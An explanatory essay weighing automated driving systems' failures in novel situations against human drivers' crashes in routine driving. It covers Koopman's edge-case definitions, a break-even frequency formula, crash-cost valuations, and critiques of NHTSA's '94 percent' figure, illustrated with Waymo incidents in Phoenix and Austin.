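# Weighing machine failures in novel situations against human failures in routine driving

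## The two kinds of failure and how to tell them apart

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that does all the driving, within set conditions, with no human driver in the car. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, runs such taxis in several American cities. Human drivers and automated systems tend to fail in different circumstances. People crash mostly on familiar roads, because of distraction, drink, speed and fatigue, and they often cope when something unusual happens. Automated systems avoid most of these errors but can fail in situations they weren't prepared for. To compare the damage from these two patterns, we first have to decide which crashes count as routine and which as novel.

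A typical human failure is the rear-end crash on the way to work. For the 100-Car Naturalistic Driving Study, researchers fitted cars with cameras and radar and recorded people on their everyday trips. *Analyses of Rear-End Crashes and Near-Crashes* (Lee, Llaneras and colleagues, 2007) covers the 7,024 rear-end events in those recordings. In 15 of them, the recorded driver struck the vehicle ahead. About 87 percent of those crashes involved distraction, and close to half of the drivers neither braked nor steered. Most of the rear-end events happened in clear weather, on dry, straight and level roads. Fifteen crashes is a small sample, and the recordings are some twenty years old. But distraction was also more common in the 380 near-crashes (42 percent) than in the 5,783 milder incidents (25 percent).

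The machine's failure looks different. On December 11, 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a backwards-facing pickup at an angle across a turn lane and a traffic lane. A Waymo car hit the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and a few minutes later another Waymo car hit the same pickup. Neither car carried riders, nobody was hurt and the damage was minor. Waymo explained in *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) that its software misjudged where the pickup would go next because the pickup and the tow truck pointed in different directions.

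### The two arguments

Those who trust people more than machines point to common sense. Ed Olson, who runs the automated-vehicle company May Mobility, told Tech Brew that a 16-year-old fresh from driver's education has a "superpower": the ability to reason through a situation that never came up in class, despite having little experience on the road. Olson argues that collecting odd cases one at a time cannot give a machine the same ability, because there will always be new ones.

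In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Phil Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, describes once seeing a person at the roadside and a dog in the middle of the road while he was driving. He might have driven between them, but something felt wrong and he slowed down. The dog was standing on its hind legs, straining against a cable leash that he could not see. The anecdote is one-sided, since drivers who snag the leash seldom write about it, but it illustrates how a person can notice that a scene is odd before understanding why, and can gain time by slowing down.

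The opposing argument starts from how many people ordinary driving hurts. Bruce Schneier, in *AI vs. Human Drivers* (2025), quotes a neurosurgeon who calls driverless cars a "public health breakthrough". The surgeon writes that more than 39,000 Americans died in motor vehicle crashes in one year and that 10,000 crash victims come to emergency rooms every day. Software does not drink or text, so a machine that stayed attentive on ordinary roads could prevent a large share of this harm even if it handled unusual events badly.

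An older Scientific American article said that self-driving cars do not get tired, angry or drunk, but that they could not yet match human skill in uncertain and ambiguous situations. It added that much of their safety data came from western states, often in good weather. The machines have improved a great deal since then, but the disagreement still has the same structure. The two arguments are compatible, because Olson's is about how well a driver copes once a strange event has begun, and the surgeon's is about the harm that accumulates in routine driving. If both are right, the answer depends on how common strange events are and how much harm each one does.

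### Basic terms

SAE International, an engineering body, defines the levels of driving automation. At Level 2, a person must watch the road and correct the car. This comparison excludes Level 2 systems because the person and the system share responsibility for a crash. Waymo describes its cars as Level 4. The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, explains in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) that a Level 4 vehicle handles all of the driving without human intervention, but only in specific areas or conditions.

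A driving system's operating conditions are the places, roads, speeds and weather in which it may drive. A system that never drives in snow will have no crashes in snow, so comparing its record with that of people who drive all winter would make it look safer than it is. The fair standard is a human benchmark, the crash rate of human drivers matched as far as possible for place and road type.

Developers build driving software from training data, which are recordings and other examples. Machine learning finds statistical patterns in these data, and the software applies those patterns to new scenes. Koopman's simplest example is a system trained only on data collected on sunny days. It might well struggle in rain, which changes both the camera images and how the car responds to its controls.

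Driverless cars also use remote assistance, in which a person at a distance gives advice or makes a decision when the car's software can't choose an action with enough confidence. Koopman therefore regards current robotaxis as a hybrid of computer and human.

A crash rate is the number of vehicles involved in crashes of a stated severity per million miles driven. If ten cars in a fleet are in injury crashes over five million miles, the rate is two per million. The severity needs to be stated because definitions vary widely. Lee and colleagues counted any contact that measurably transferred energy, including contact with a roadside barrier, but many such contacts never appear in police reports. A base rate is how often a kind of event occurs per mile, regardless of how well the driver handles it. For example, the base rate of children running into the road includes the times when the driver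 stops before hitting the child.

### The four cells

A situation is routine if it is common in the experience of the driver being judged, whether human or machine. It is novel if it is rare or absent in that driver's experience or training data. Novel situations include new combinations of ordinary things. Every crash falls into one of four categories, depending on whether the driver was human or machine and whether the situation was routine or novel.

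| | Routine situation | Novel situation |
|---|---|---|
| **Human driver** | Harm on familiar roads in ordinary traffic, such as the commuter who looks down and hits a stopped car | Harm in events the driver has seldom or never met, such as a first skid on ice |
| **Automated driving system** | Harm in scenes the fleet meets constantly, such as traffic signals, merging cars and stopped buses | Harm in scenes absent from or rare in the training data, such as the pickup towed backwards |

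The sum of each row is all the harm that one kind of driver causes. This total does not depend on where the line between routine and novel situations falls, because reclassifying a crash only moves it to another cell in the same row. The line matters for explaining the total, or for predicting how it will change in a new city where novel situations are more or less common.

Reading down a column is riskier, because novelty depends on the driver and the two cells of a column may hold different events. An underpass that floods every spring is familiar to a person who has driven through the district for years, but the water is new to a system whose training data come from dry streets. Drivers pass road crews with hand-held stop signs every summer, but a developer that kept its test cars away from construction zones would have few recordings of such crews. Mild weather can have the same effect.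 *Missing Rare Events in Autonomous Vehicle Simulation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) gives the example of a light haze that a person would hardly notice but that makes a machine's perception fail.

In *Edge Cases For Self Driving Cars*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks describes such scenes from his own neighbourhood, a district of narrow one-way streets in Cambridge, Massachusetts. When a car has stopped in the only lane, a local driver can often tell whether the person in front is texting and will move after a gentle toot, or is helping a frail resident out of an eldercare home, in which case any toot would be rude. At the time, companies still promised driverless fleets by 2020, and Brooks used these scenes to argue that the work would take much longer.

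A reader named Brad commented on the essay that fleets would soon gather thousands of human lifetimes of experience, and that people fail in strange road situations all the time. Both points are fair. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year for 50 years covers 600,000 miles. Waymo had passed 10 million driverless miles by February 2024, or about 17 such lifetimes. An event that occurs once in 600,000 miles might therefore happen to a person once in a lifetime and to that fleet 17 times. That is more than any one driver gets, but still a tiny part of the fleet's data. A situation's frequency per mile is a better measure of novelty than its raw count, because by raw count almost everything would become routine for a large enough fleet.

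### Koopman's edge cases

Engineers usually call novel situations "edge cases", and Koopman has done the most to define the term. He begins with out-of-distribution situations, meaning those statistically unlike the data from which the system learned. If each recorded drive is a dot on a chart, dry days form one cluster and wet days another. He then adds two points outside both clusters.

Point A falls between the clusters and might represent a damp road with no puddles after rain. The system has no category for this condition and could arbitrarily treat the road as fully dry or fully wet. Point B lies far from all the clusters, like a frozen road or a flood, and the training data give no basis for any response there. Most people picture something like Point B when they hear of a machine failing in the unknown, but Point A is more troublesome for anyone classifying crashes because few people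 would consider a damp road unusual.

Other edge cases contain no unfamiliar objects. Koopman describes a stop sign, a pole and a pedestrian, all of which any good training set will include. If the pole is fixed in the ground and the person is resting a hand on it, the car should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and go. If the person is a construction worker holding up a loose pole, the car should stop and stay stopped until the worker turns the sign to "slow". A driver must also wait when a stop sign swings out from a school bus, but can ignore one that is folded back or printed on a student's T-shirt. We have to count familiar situations rather than familiar objects, because all of these scenes would seem routine if judged by their objects alone.

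Koopman suggests defining edge cases as things that are under-represented in the training data or missing from it. This definition does not depend on whether people find the situation rare, or even on whether it is common on the road. It agrees with the definition of a novel situation given above, but Koopman goes further and says that, equipment defects aside, a driverless car that makes a mistake "has by definition encountered an edge case".

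Companies and their supporters like to excuse an embarrassing incident by calling it a rare edge case. Under Koopman's wording, every mistake is instead evidence of a gap in training that someone has to close. This is a useful rule for engineers, but it fails as a rule for comparing drivers because it makes one of the four cells empty before anyone has looked at a crash.

Suppose a fleet makes a million left turns across traffic and crashes in 20 of them. Left turns are routine, so these would naturally count as 20 routine failures. Under Koopman's sentence, however, each of those 20 turns must have contained something under-trained, so they count as novel, and the remaining 999,980 turns show a perfect record. A fleet that crashed in 2,000 of its million turns would also show a perfect record in routine driving, so no evidence could reveal a machine that is bad at ordinary traffic. The same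 reasoning would excuse the commuter's crash into the stopped car as the result of too little practice with stopped cars. Nobody accepts that explanation for a person with twenty years of commuting, and the recordings show that the driver crashed because they were looking elsewhere.

The difficulty here is measurement, and it would remain even if training worked perfectly. Koopman expects objections but attributes them to doubts about whether training can be improved. He also notes that training meant to fix an edge case might not work, citing a school district that tried and failed to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. If developers supply the missing examples and the failures continue, "under-trained" no longer means that the car lacked examples, only that it still fails.

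In their 2019 paper, Koopman, Kane and Black defined an edge case as a rare situation that still needs specific design attention. They distinguished it from a corner case, which is a combination of normal conditions, such as ice, low sun, heavy traffic and a pedestrian. They wrote that a corner case is not an edge case if the system can handle it without special design work, and that an edge case stops being one once engineers have dealt with it. Whether a situation counts as an edge case therefore depends on how the machine performs in it, which is what a comparison is supposed to measure.

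### A workable sorting rule

Anyone comparing the two kinds of failure should keep Koopman's test of under-representation but should not treat a failure as evidence that the situation was novel. They should classify situations as routine or novel by how often they occur, before looking at who crashed.

Telling the two kinds of failure apart starts with describing each situation by what was present beforehand: the road layout, the signals, the weather, and the other road users and what they were doing. The description leaves out the driver's own condition. A stopped car ahead is a routine situation whether the person approaching it is alert, drunk or reading a message. Describing only the scene also avoids the errors in police records of causes, which would put many crashes in the wrong category. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety matched nearly 17,000 crashes to data from phone apps,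 and its *Study shows police reports undercount cellphone use before crashes* (2026) puts the undercount at a factor of at least seven.

The list of situations should come from recordings of driving in general, including the trips on which nothing happened. Koopman, Kane and Black explain that crash records are not enough because people handle some common situations so reliably that these hardly appear in crash data, and a machine might fail in those situations.

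The hardest choice is how finely to describe a scene. With enough detail every event is novel, and with too little every event is driving on a road. A reasonable standard is to separate two scenes only when a competent driver ought to behave differently in them. Under that standard, a fixed stop sign and a hand-held one count as different scenes, but a grey pole and a green one count as the same.

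One could set the threshold for a routine situation at one occurrence per 10,000 miles of the driver's own past driving, which for many people is about once a year. The figure is arbitrary, so a careful analyst would repeat the sorting with thresholds ten times higher and ten times lower to see whether the conclusion holds. It matters more to set the figure in advance and apply it equally to people and machines. For a machine, the count should cover real driving up to the date of the event. Simulator practice is better treated as preparation, like a skid course for a person, because a developer could otherwise make any situation "routine" overnight by generating copies of it. Good preparation will still count in the machine's favor by lowering its crash rate.

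### Three borderline events

On the morning of January 12, 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. The weather was clear and the road dry. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, an empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Its software sent remote assistance a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there was no crash.

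This was a routine situation for the machine, as it is for people who drive at school hours, despite the confused traffic and the call for help. Education Week (2026) quotes Waymo's chief safety officer as saying that the company's cars safely navigate "thousands of school bus encounters weekly". Waymo's recall the month before had covered 3,067 vehicles. Even if "thousands" means only two thousand, a car would have to average almost 40 miles an hour, day and night, for such encounters to be rarer than once in 10,000 miles. The other drivers' behaviour does not change what a competent driver should do, which is to stay stopped. The failure was also not a single lapse. Texas officials had counted at least 19 illegal passes between the start of the school year and the December recall, as The Star reported in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*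 (2026). The agent's wrong answer belongs in the machine's row too, because remote assistance is part of what replaces the driver in the car.

The pickup in Phoenix is borderline for a different reason. Most drivers regularly see vehicles under tow, but this one faced backwards and jutted into the next lane. A load like that needs more room than an ordinary tow, so it counts as a separate situation. Waymo called the scenario rare without giving a frequency, and it is hard to believe that anyone meets it as often as once in 10,000 miles. It is therefore provisionally novel for both people and machines, and both collisions go in the machine's novel cell. Waymo finished updating its fleet on January 12, 2024. The situation remains novel after that date, even if every car now handles it correctly, because the update did not change how often badly towed pickups appear.

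The last event shows how broadly the label can be applied. Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* mentions a string of "edge-case" failures in the city, including vehicles driving past lowered railroad crossing arms. People who live near a rail line see lowered arms every day and know what they mean. Whether the failures were novel for the machine depends on how often its cars had met lowered arms, and that count would be in the company's logs. If the cars had met them more than once in 10,000 miles, the failures were routine. If the cars had worked mainly in districts without level crossings, the failures were novel. The mistake itself is not evidence either way. Without the count, an analyst should leave the event unsorted and calculate the split both ways. Any harm from such a failure would count toward the machine's total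 in either case.

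## Calculating which driver does more damage

Once every crash has a cell, comparing the two drivers is mostly arithmetic. A driver's total harm per million miles is the harm in routine situations plus the harm in novel ones. The novel part depends on how often novel events happen and how much harm each one does:

total harm = R + f × N

R is routine harm per million miles, f is the number of novel events per million miles, and N is the average harm per novel event, including events that end without a crash. If one event in ten ends in an injury crash, N is 0.1 injury crashes.

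Engineers who test automated driving use a more detailed version of this sum. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) multiplies the frequency of each scenario within a system's operating conditions by the chance of a crash and the consequences of that crash, then adds up the results. The formula above combines the same scenarios into two groups.

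Government economists treat rare disasters the same way. The Federal Highway Administration's guide *Best Practices for Resilience Investment BCA* includes a hypothetical double-decker freeway with a 0.1 percent chance each year of collapsing in an earthquake. Strengthening it would prevent deaths and injuries valued at about $394 million in a collapse, so the expected benefit is about $394,000 a year.

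Both drivers need the same list of novel events, even though different things are novel to people and machines. It makes sense to use the machine's list, because the dispute is about events that its experience did not cover. N for people then measures how they fare in those same events, including any that are familiar to them. The flooded underpass goes on the list although local drivers know it well. If the fleet drives on ice every winter, a skid on ice stays off the list, and any harm from skids goes into R for both drivers.

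Under the threshold suggested earlier, each kind of novel situation occurs less than once in 10,000 miles, or fewer than 100 times per million miles. But f is the total for all kinds, so it can be much higher than 100.

Some novel situations, such as haze, are lasting conditions, so counting them as events makes little sense. For these, *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) uses the share of driving time spent in the condition and the rate of dangerous behaviour during it. The same can be done with miles. If 1 percent of a fleet's miles are driven in haze, and the fleet has 20 injury crashes per million miles in haze, then haze adds 0.2 injury crashes per million miles to the total.

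### Break-even frequency

Let Rh and Nh be the human figures and Rm and Nm the machine's. The human total is Rh + f × Nh and the machine's is Rm + f × Nm. Moving the routine terms to one side and the novel terms to the other, the machine does less damage when

Rh − Rm > f × (Nm − Nh)

The left side is the machine's advantage in routine driving, and the right side is the extra harm it does in novel events. A machine that passes this test has a positive risk balance, which means it causes no more total harm than comparable human driving. *Risk Management Core* (2023) credits the criterion to Germany's ethics commission on automated driving, and applies it to a single situation by estimating crosswalk deaths per hour of driving in Berlin. Such a narrow benchmark is useful for finding weak spots, but a machine could fail it and still do less damage overall than human drivers.

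Dividing both sides by the difference in harm per event gives the break-even frequency, the number of novel events per million miles at which the two totals are equal:

break-even f = (Rh − Rm) / (Nm − Nh)

The machine does less damage than people below this frequency and more above it. The formula only makes sense if the machine is better in routine driving and worse in novel events. If it is better at both, it does less damage at any frequency.

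### A worked example

Suppose people have 3.5 routine injury crashes per million miles and the machine has 0.5. Suppose also that in a novel event, a person has a 1 percent chance of an injury crash and the machine has a 10 percent chance. All these numbers are invented, though the routine rates are not far from the overall rates Waymo reports, which are 3.77 for people and 0.67 for its own cars. For now, we treat every injury crash as equally bad.

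The machine has 3.5 − 0.5 = 3 fewer crashes than the human per million miles of routine driving, but 0.10 − 0.01 = 0.09 more crashes per novel event. The two therefore crash equally often at 3 / 0.09, or about 33 novel events per million miles. That is one event every 30,000 miles, or about one every two and a half years for someone who drives 12,000 miles a year.

| Novel events per million miles | Human total | Machine total | Machine total if its novel crashes are five times as severe |
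|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 3.6 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 1.5 | 5.5 |
| 33 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 17.0 |
| 100 | 4.5 | 10.5 | 50.5 |

At 10 events per million miles, the machine does less than half as much damage as people, even though it is ten times as likely to crash in each event. At 100 events, it does more than twice as much. The human total hardly changes between these rows because people do nearly all of their damage in routine driving.

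The last column changes only the severity of the machine's crashes in novel events, making them five times as bad as an ordinary injury crash, perhaps because the machine doesn't brake for something it has failed to recognise. Nm rises from 0.1 to 0.5, and break-even falls to 3 / 0.49, or about 6 events per million miles. At 10 events, the machine now does more damage. If people's crashes in novel events were also five times as severe, break-even would be nearly the same, at 6.7.

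More generally, when people already cope well with novel events, the break-even point depends much more on how badly the machine copes than on exactly how good people are. If Olson is completely right about human reasoning and people never crash in novel events, break-even in the original example drops only from 33 to 30. If engineers instead halve the machine's crash chance to 5 percent, it rises to 75.

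The break-even rate also depends on how much routine harm there is to remove. If the human drivers were professionals with only 0.6 routine crashes per million miles, the machine's routine advantage would be 0.1 and break-even would be about one event per million miles, so the same machine would be a poor replacement almost anywhere.

Multiplying averages can give the wrong crash rate. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) splits the rate of a dangerous behaviour into how often something triggers it and how likely the behaviour is after the trigger, but warns that ignoring dependencies can make this split invalid. Suppose a fleet drives half its miles in a suburb with 2 novel events per million miles and half downtown with 18, so f is 10. An event leads to a crash 4 percent of the time in the suburb and 16 percent of the time downtown. Averaging the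 two chances gives 10 percent and a forecast of one crash per million miles. But most events happen downtown, where each is more likely to cause a crash, so the true rate is 1.48. An analyst can avoid this mistake by averaging N over events rather than over places.

### Putting deaths, injuries and damage in one unit

The factor of five was made up. To get a real one, we need a common unit for a death, a broken leg and a dented door. The usual unit is money, and the US Department of Transportation (USDOT) publishes the values that federal agencies use.

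The calculation starts with the value of a statistical life, which comes from what people pay to reduce small risks and is not the price of any particular person. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. USDOT's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department updates for prices and incomes, gives $14.2 million as the current figure, for 2025.

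Crash cost estimates can count injuries as fractions of a death. *Crash Cost Methodology 2025*, from the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, the federal agency that regulates trucks and buses, puts a minor injury at 0.003 of a statistical life, a serious one at 0.105 and a critical one at 0.593. By these fractions, about 333 minor injuries equal one death. The methodology then adds medical bills, lost work and other economic costs.

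Police reports use a coarser scale, for which USDOT (2024) also gives values. The National Safety Council's *Costs of Motor-Vehicle Injuries* has two sets of figures for 2024. One covers only economic costs such as wages, medical care and administration. The other, labeled comprehensive, also includes lost quality of life.

| Outcome for one person | USDOT, 2023 dollars | National Safety Council, comprehensive | National Safety Council, economic only |
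|---|---|---|---|
| Death | $13,200,000 | $14,393,000 | $2,050,000 |
| Disabling injury | $1,254,700 | $1,167,000 | $174,000 |
| Evident, less serious injury | $246,900 | $253,000 | $45,000 |
| Possible injury | $118,000 | $138,000 | $28,000 |
| No injury | $5,300 | $19,000 | $7,700 |

Multiplying the rate of each outcome by its dollar value converts a real crash record into a single measure of harm. *Quick Facts 2024*, from the federal road safety agency NHTSA, reports 1.19 deaths and 74 injuries per 100 million miles on all American roads. At the FHWA guide's values of $13.7 million per death and $238,500 per injury of unknown severity, the harm is about $340,000 per million miles. Deaths account for 48 percent of that harm, though they are fewer than 2 percent of the casualties.

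The comparison depends on the ratio between the prices of different outcomes, and hardly at all on their overall level. If every price rises by 5 percent, the top and bottom of the break-even fraction rise by the same proportion and the answer stays the same. The ratio depends heavily on whether the prices include quality of life.

In *The Economic and Societal Impact of Motor Vehicle Crashes, 2019 (Revised)*, Blincoe, Miller and colleagues (2023) estimate the economic cost of American crashes in 2019 at $340 billion and the full harm, including lost quality of life, at $1.37 trillion. Crashes that only damaged property accounted for 30 percent of the economic cost but about 7 percent of the full harm, while deaths accounted for about 17 percent of the cost and about 30 percent of the harm.

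Suppose a machine prevents one death but dents 1,000 more cars. The National Safety Council puts damage without injury at $6,600 per vehicle, so the dents cost $6.6 million. That is more than three times the economic cost of a death but less than half the comprehensive cost, so the machine looks worse on the first basis and better on the second. The Council advises against using its economic figures to value future safety because they leave out people's desire to live longer and in good health, so the comprehensive figures are the right ones for comparing drivers.

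We can check the factor of five using USDOT's crash values, which are $14.8 million for a fatal crash, $329,500 for a crash with non-fatal injuries and $9,500 for a damage-only crash. One fatal crash therefore counts as much as 45 injury crashes, and one injury crash as much as 35 damage-only crashes. For the machine's crashes in novel events to average five times an ordinary injury crash, about one in eleven would have to be fatal. That share is high, since NHTSA counted about 62 people injured for every person killed in 2024.

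Still, the type of crash can make a large difference. The Nebraska Department of Transportation puts the average cost of a rear-end crash in a city at $110,900 and of a pedestrian crash at $1,327,760, about twelve times as much. A factor of five would be quite plausible if a machine's novel failures mostly involved pedestrians, but the factor would be far below one if they were mostly scrapes like the two with the towed pickup. If crashes in novel events only damaged property, for both drivers, and the crash chances were still 1 and 10 percent, break-even would rise from 33 to nearly 1,160 events per million miles.

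A smaller error is to confuse crash counts with vehicle counts. The crash rates used here count vehicles involved, but the USDOT cost figures are per crash and assume 1.77 vehicles in a damage-only crash. Multiplying the rate by the cost therefore counts many crashes nearly twice. The analyst should convert both drivers' records to the same basis before calculating costs.

*Pass-Fail Criteria for Scenario-Based Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2020) proposes a separate maximum rate for each level of severity, which avoids having to combine deaths and minor damage into a single total. But separate rates don't show which driver does more damage when one causes more deaths and the other more injuries. Even when a single total is used, the driver with the lower total isn't necessarily acceptable, because the total doesn't show who gets hurt.

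### Counting human adaptability twice

The human crash rate already reflects people's skill at avoiding crashes, because a crash that someone avoids is never counted. People do avoid many crashes. Koopman (2023), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Autonomous Vehicles*, pointed out that people can compensate for one another's errors, which takes more than following the rules of the road. Giving them extra credit for this skill would count it twice, which is an easy mistake to make in this comparison.

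The reading list for Koopman's talk includes a Jalopnik headline, "Human Drivers Avoid Crashes 99.999819% of the Time". If the figure is per mile, it equals 1.81 crashes per million miles. The percentage is just the crash rate subtracted from 100 percent, so it isn't a new argument for human drivers.

In the worked example, with 30 novel events per million miles, people have 3.8 injury crashes and the machine has 3.5, so the machine does slightly less damage. If people handled those events as badly as the machine, they would have 2.7 more crashes per million miles, but the 3.8 already reflects their adaptability. Someone who subtracts the 2.7 again gets 1.1 and wrongly concludes that people are three times as safe as the machine. In general, this double counting halves the break-even frequency, here from 33 to about 17 novel events per million miles.

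Transport economists face the same problem of double counting when they assess road projects. A faster road raises the price of nearby houses, mainly because it shortens people's journeys. USDOT therefore tells applicants not to count the price increase on top of the time saved. USDOT's *Preparing a Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2026) also tells them to compare a project with what would happen without it. Without the machine, today's drivers would be driving, so the comparison should include both their quick thinking and their phone use.

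The matching mistake on the machine's side is to add a penalty for the towed pickup collisions. A fleet's measured crash rate already includes its crashes in novel situations, so the penalty counts those collisions twice. Adding an allowance for rare events the fleet has not yet encountered is legitimate, but it requires an estimate of how often they occur.

Adaptability should have its own term when the human figure omits it. An analyst who has only Rh, the harm in routine driving, has to add f × Nh before the comparison is complete. People's skill at adapting makes Nh small, and it should be counted only there.

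### When the totals are not enough

If we know the total harm each driver causes in the same place and period, we can compare the totals directly. Splitting the harm into routine and novel is useful when we want to apply the record elsewhere.

Suppose the machine in the worked example moves from a city with 10 novel events per million miles to one with 40, and nothing else changes. In the old city the totals were 3.6 for people and 1.5 for the machine, so a company might reasonably advertise a 58 percent reduction. In the new city the totals are 3.9 for people and 4.5 for the machine. No one could have predicted this reversal from the old totals alone, because they do not show how much of the machine's harm came from novel events.

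The measured totals can still show how many additional novel events per million miles would erase the machine's lead. That number is the gap between the totals divided by Nm − Nh. In Phoenix, Waymo reports 0.56 injury crashes per million miles against a human benchmark of 1.95. In San Francisco, the figures are 0.67 and 6.71. With the invented difference of 0.09 per event, it would take about 15 more events per million miles to erase the lead in Phoenix and about 67 in San Francisco. Waymo's rates are similar in the two cities, so nearly all of the difference between them comes from the human benchmark.

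Routine harm also varies by place. Koopman notes that deaths per mile in 2019 were 3.4 times as high in South Carolina as in Massachusetts. A developer entering a new city should therefore re-estimate every term. For rare events such as floods, USDOT asks applicants to use the frequency in the project's own area rather than in a much broader one, and the same rule makes sense for f.

New software raises a similar problem because the old total no longer applies. Suppose an update halves the machine's chance of crashing in a novel event, from 10 to 5 percent, but raises its routine rate from 0.5 to 1.2 crashes per million miles. At 10 novel events per million miles, its total rises from 1.5 to 1.7, so the update does harm. At 100 events, the total falls from 10.5 to 6.2. The two versions break even at 14 events per million miles, so a developer could be right to install the update in one city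 and hold it back in another.

The frequency f can also change while the city and the software stay the same. A season of roadworks raises it, and the automated cars themselves might too. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) warns that researchers often take the frequency of dangerous scenarios from human traffic, although automated cars may drive differently and so meet different situations. If people cut in front of a cautious automated car more often, the machine's f is higher than a human driver's, and each driver's N needs its own f.

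A driverless car's crash rate also depends on the human drivers around it, who can prevent a crash by braking in time when it does something odd. As driverless cars replace more of those drivers, this help may shrink, and both Rm and Nm could rise even if the software stays the same. Alternatively, driverless cars may turn out to be better at avoiding one another. Crash records from streets where nearly all the other drivers are human can't show which will happen.

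## Measuring the harm people cause in ordinary driving

The break-even formula depends heavily on Rh, the harm people cause in routine situations, but nobody publishes that figure. Police and researchers label crashes by what the driver did wrong or what the car hit, so an analyst has to infer the split between routine and novel situations from those labels.

An estimated 36,640 people died on American roads in 2025, or 1.10 per 100 million miles driven, according to NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* puts the toll for the first half of 2026 at 16,750, or 1.02 per 100 million miles.

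In 2024, the latest year with a full breakdown, 39,254 people died in traffic crashes. NHTSA's *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026) links 30 percent of those deaths to drivers with at least 0.08 grams of alcohol per deciliter of blood, 29 percent to speeding, 8.2 percent to distraction and 1.6 percent to drowsiness. Speeding includes driving too fast for the conditions, even below the posted limit.

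These shares add up to 69 percent, but that total counts some deaths twice because many drunk drivers also speed. Of the 41,912 drivers of cars and light trucks in fatal crashes that year, 9,078 were over the alcohol limit and 7,439 were speeding, including 3,008 who were doing both. About 32 percent were drunk, speeding or both. If the overlap is similar for deaths, alcohol, speeding or both played a part in about 48 percent of deaths, rather than the 59 percent found by adding the two shares.

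The other 68 percent of drivers include sober people hit by drunk drivers and people who made everyday mistakes, such as misjudging a gap, so they did not necessarily face anything unusual.

The distraction figure is the least reliable of the four. NHTSA's *Distracted Driving in 2024* (2026) explains that some police forms have a box for distraction and others leave it to the officer's written account. It also quotes researchers who used recordings of people driving to estimate that distraction was involved in 29 percent of all crashes in 2019, with 10,546 deaths and $395 billion of harm. Their death count is more than three times the number that police reports linked to distraction in 2024.

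Koopman points out that average death rates include drunk drivers, speeders and people without seat belts, and that fully functional drivers are much safer. The average is the right benchmark if driverless cars replace a typical mix of trips. If they mostly replace sober taxi drivers, the benchmark, Rh, is lower.

Drink and speed explain much of the harm, but they don't show whether it happened in routine situations. A drunk driver can crash at an ordinary junction or in a flooded underpass.

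### The survey behind the "94 percent"

The best American evidence on what happens just before a crash is nearly twenty years old. From July 2005 to December 2007, researchers working for NHTSA listened to police and ambulance radio and went to crashes before anyone had cleared them. They interviewed drivers and witnesses, inspected the vehicles and the road, and collected data on at least 600 points. NHTSA's *National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation Survey* (2008) uses 5,471 of these crashes, weighted to represent about 2.19 million nationwide.

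For each crash, the researchers first identified the critical event, the one that made the collision unavoidable, such as a car turning across another's path. They then normally named one "critical reason" for that event. NHTSA's *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated* (2015) defines this as the immediate reason for the event, and often the last failure in the chain leading to the crash. The researchers assigned it to a driver in 94 percent of crashes, to a vehicle in 2 percent and to the road or weather in 2 percent. They could not name one in the remaining 2 percent.

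| Type of driver error | Examples | Share of crashes assigned to drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Inattention, distraction, not looking properly | 41% |
| Decision | Driving too fast for the conditions, misjudging a gap, an illegal maneuver | 33% |
| Performance | Overcorrecting, poor steering | 11% |
| Non-performance | Most often falling asleep | 7% |
| Other | | 8% |

The sample covers only crashes between 6 a.m. and midnight, so it misses the hours when many drunk and tired people are on the road. It includes only crashes where an ambulance came and at least one car or light truck needed towing, which excludes most minor collisions. The researchers mainly checked vehicles from the outside, so they could easily miss a hidden fault. The survey took place before most drivers owned a smartphone.

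### What the critics get right

Companies developing driverless cars have used the 94 percent figure to predict how many crashes their technology will prevent. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety and Deployment*, by Shetty, Tavafoghi and colleagues, describes the industry's claim that its technology, once mature, will eliminate all crashes attributed to human error. But the figure is based on what NHTSA calls the "critical reason" for a crash, which the agency says is not meant as the cause of the crash or as a finding of fault.

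A former senior safety adviser to the agency makes the same objection in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*. A driver's error may be the last in a chain of causes that also includes poor lighting or a badly designed road. The adviser adds that automation moves human error from drivers to the people who write the software, rather than removing it.

One of the survey's cases shows how a single label can obscure other factors in a crash. A woman in a pickup truck tried to pass a minivan on a curving highway in heavy rain. She felt the back of the truck slip, lost control, and hit a concrete barrier and then the minivan. Her rear tires had 1/32 of an inch of tread left. The researchers recorded driving too fast for the conditions as the critical reason and listed the tires and the wet road as associated factors, although better tires or a lower speed might have prevented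 the crash.

The objection is correct, so we can't use 94 percent as the share of crashes that automation would prevent. It is a much weaker argument against the claim that people mostly crash in routine situations, because passing another vehicle in the rain is common whether we blame the tires, the road or the driver.

The same is true of a case that Shetty and colleagues use to show that some crashes involve no obvious mistake. A driver waits to turn left while a queue of oncoming cars, also waiting to turn, blocks the view of the next lane. A car comes down that lane, and neither driver sees the other until it is too late. They call this an information gap and separate it from overt errors such as drunk driving, speeding and breaking traffic rules. They cite several studies that put the share of crashes involving overt errors closer to 50 percent than to 94 percent.

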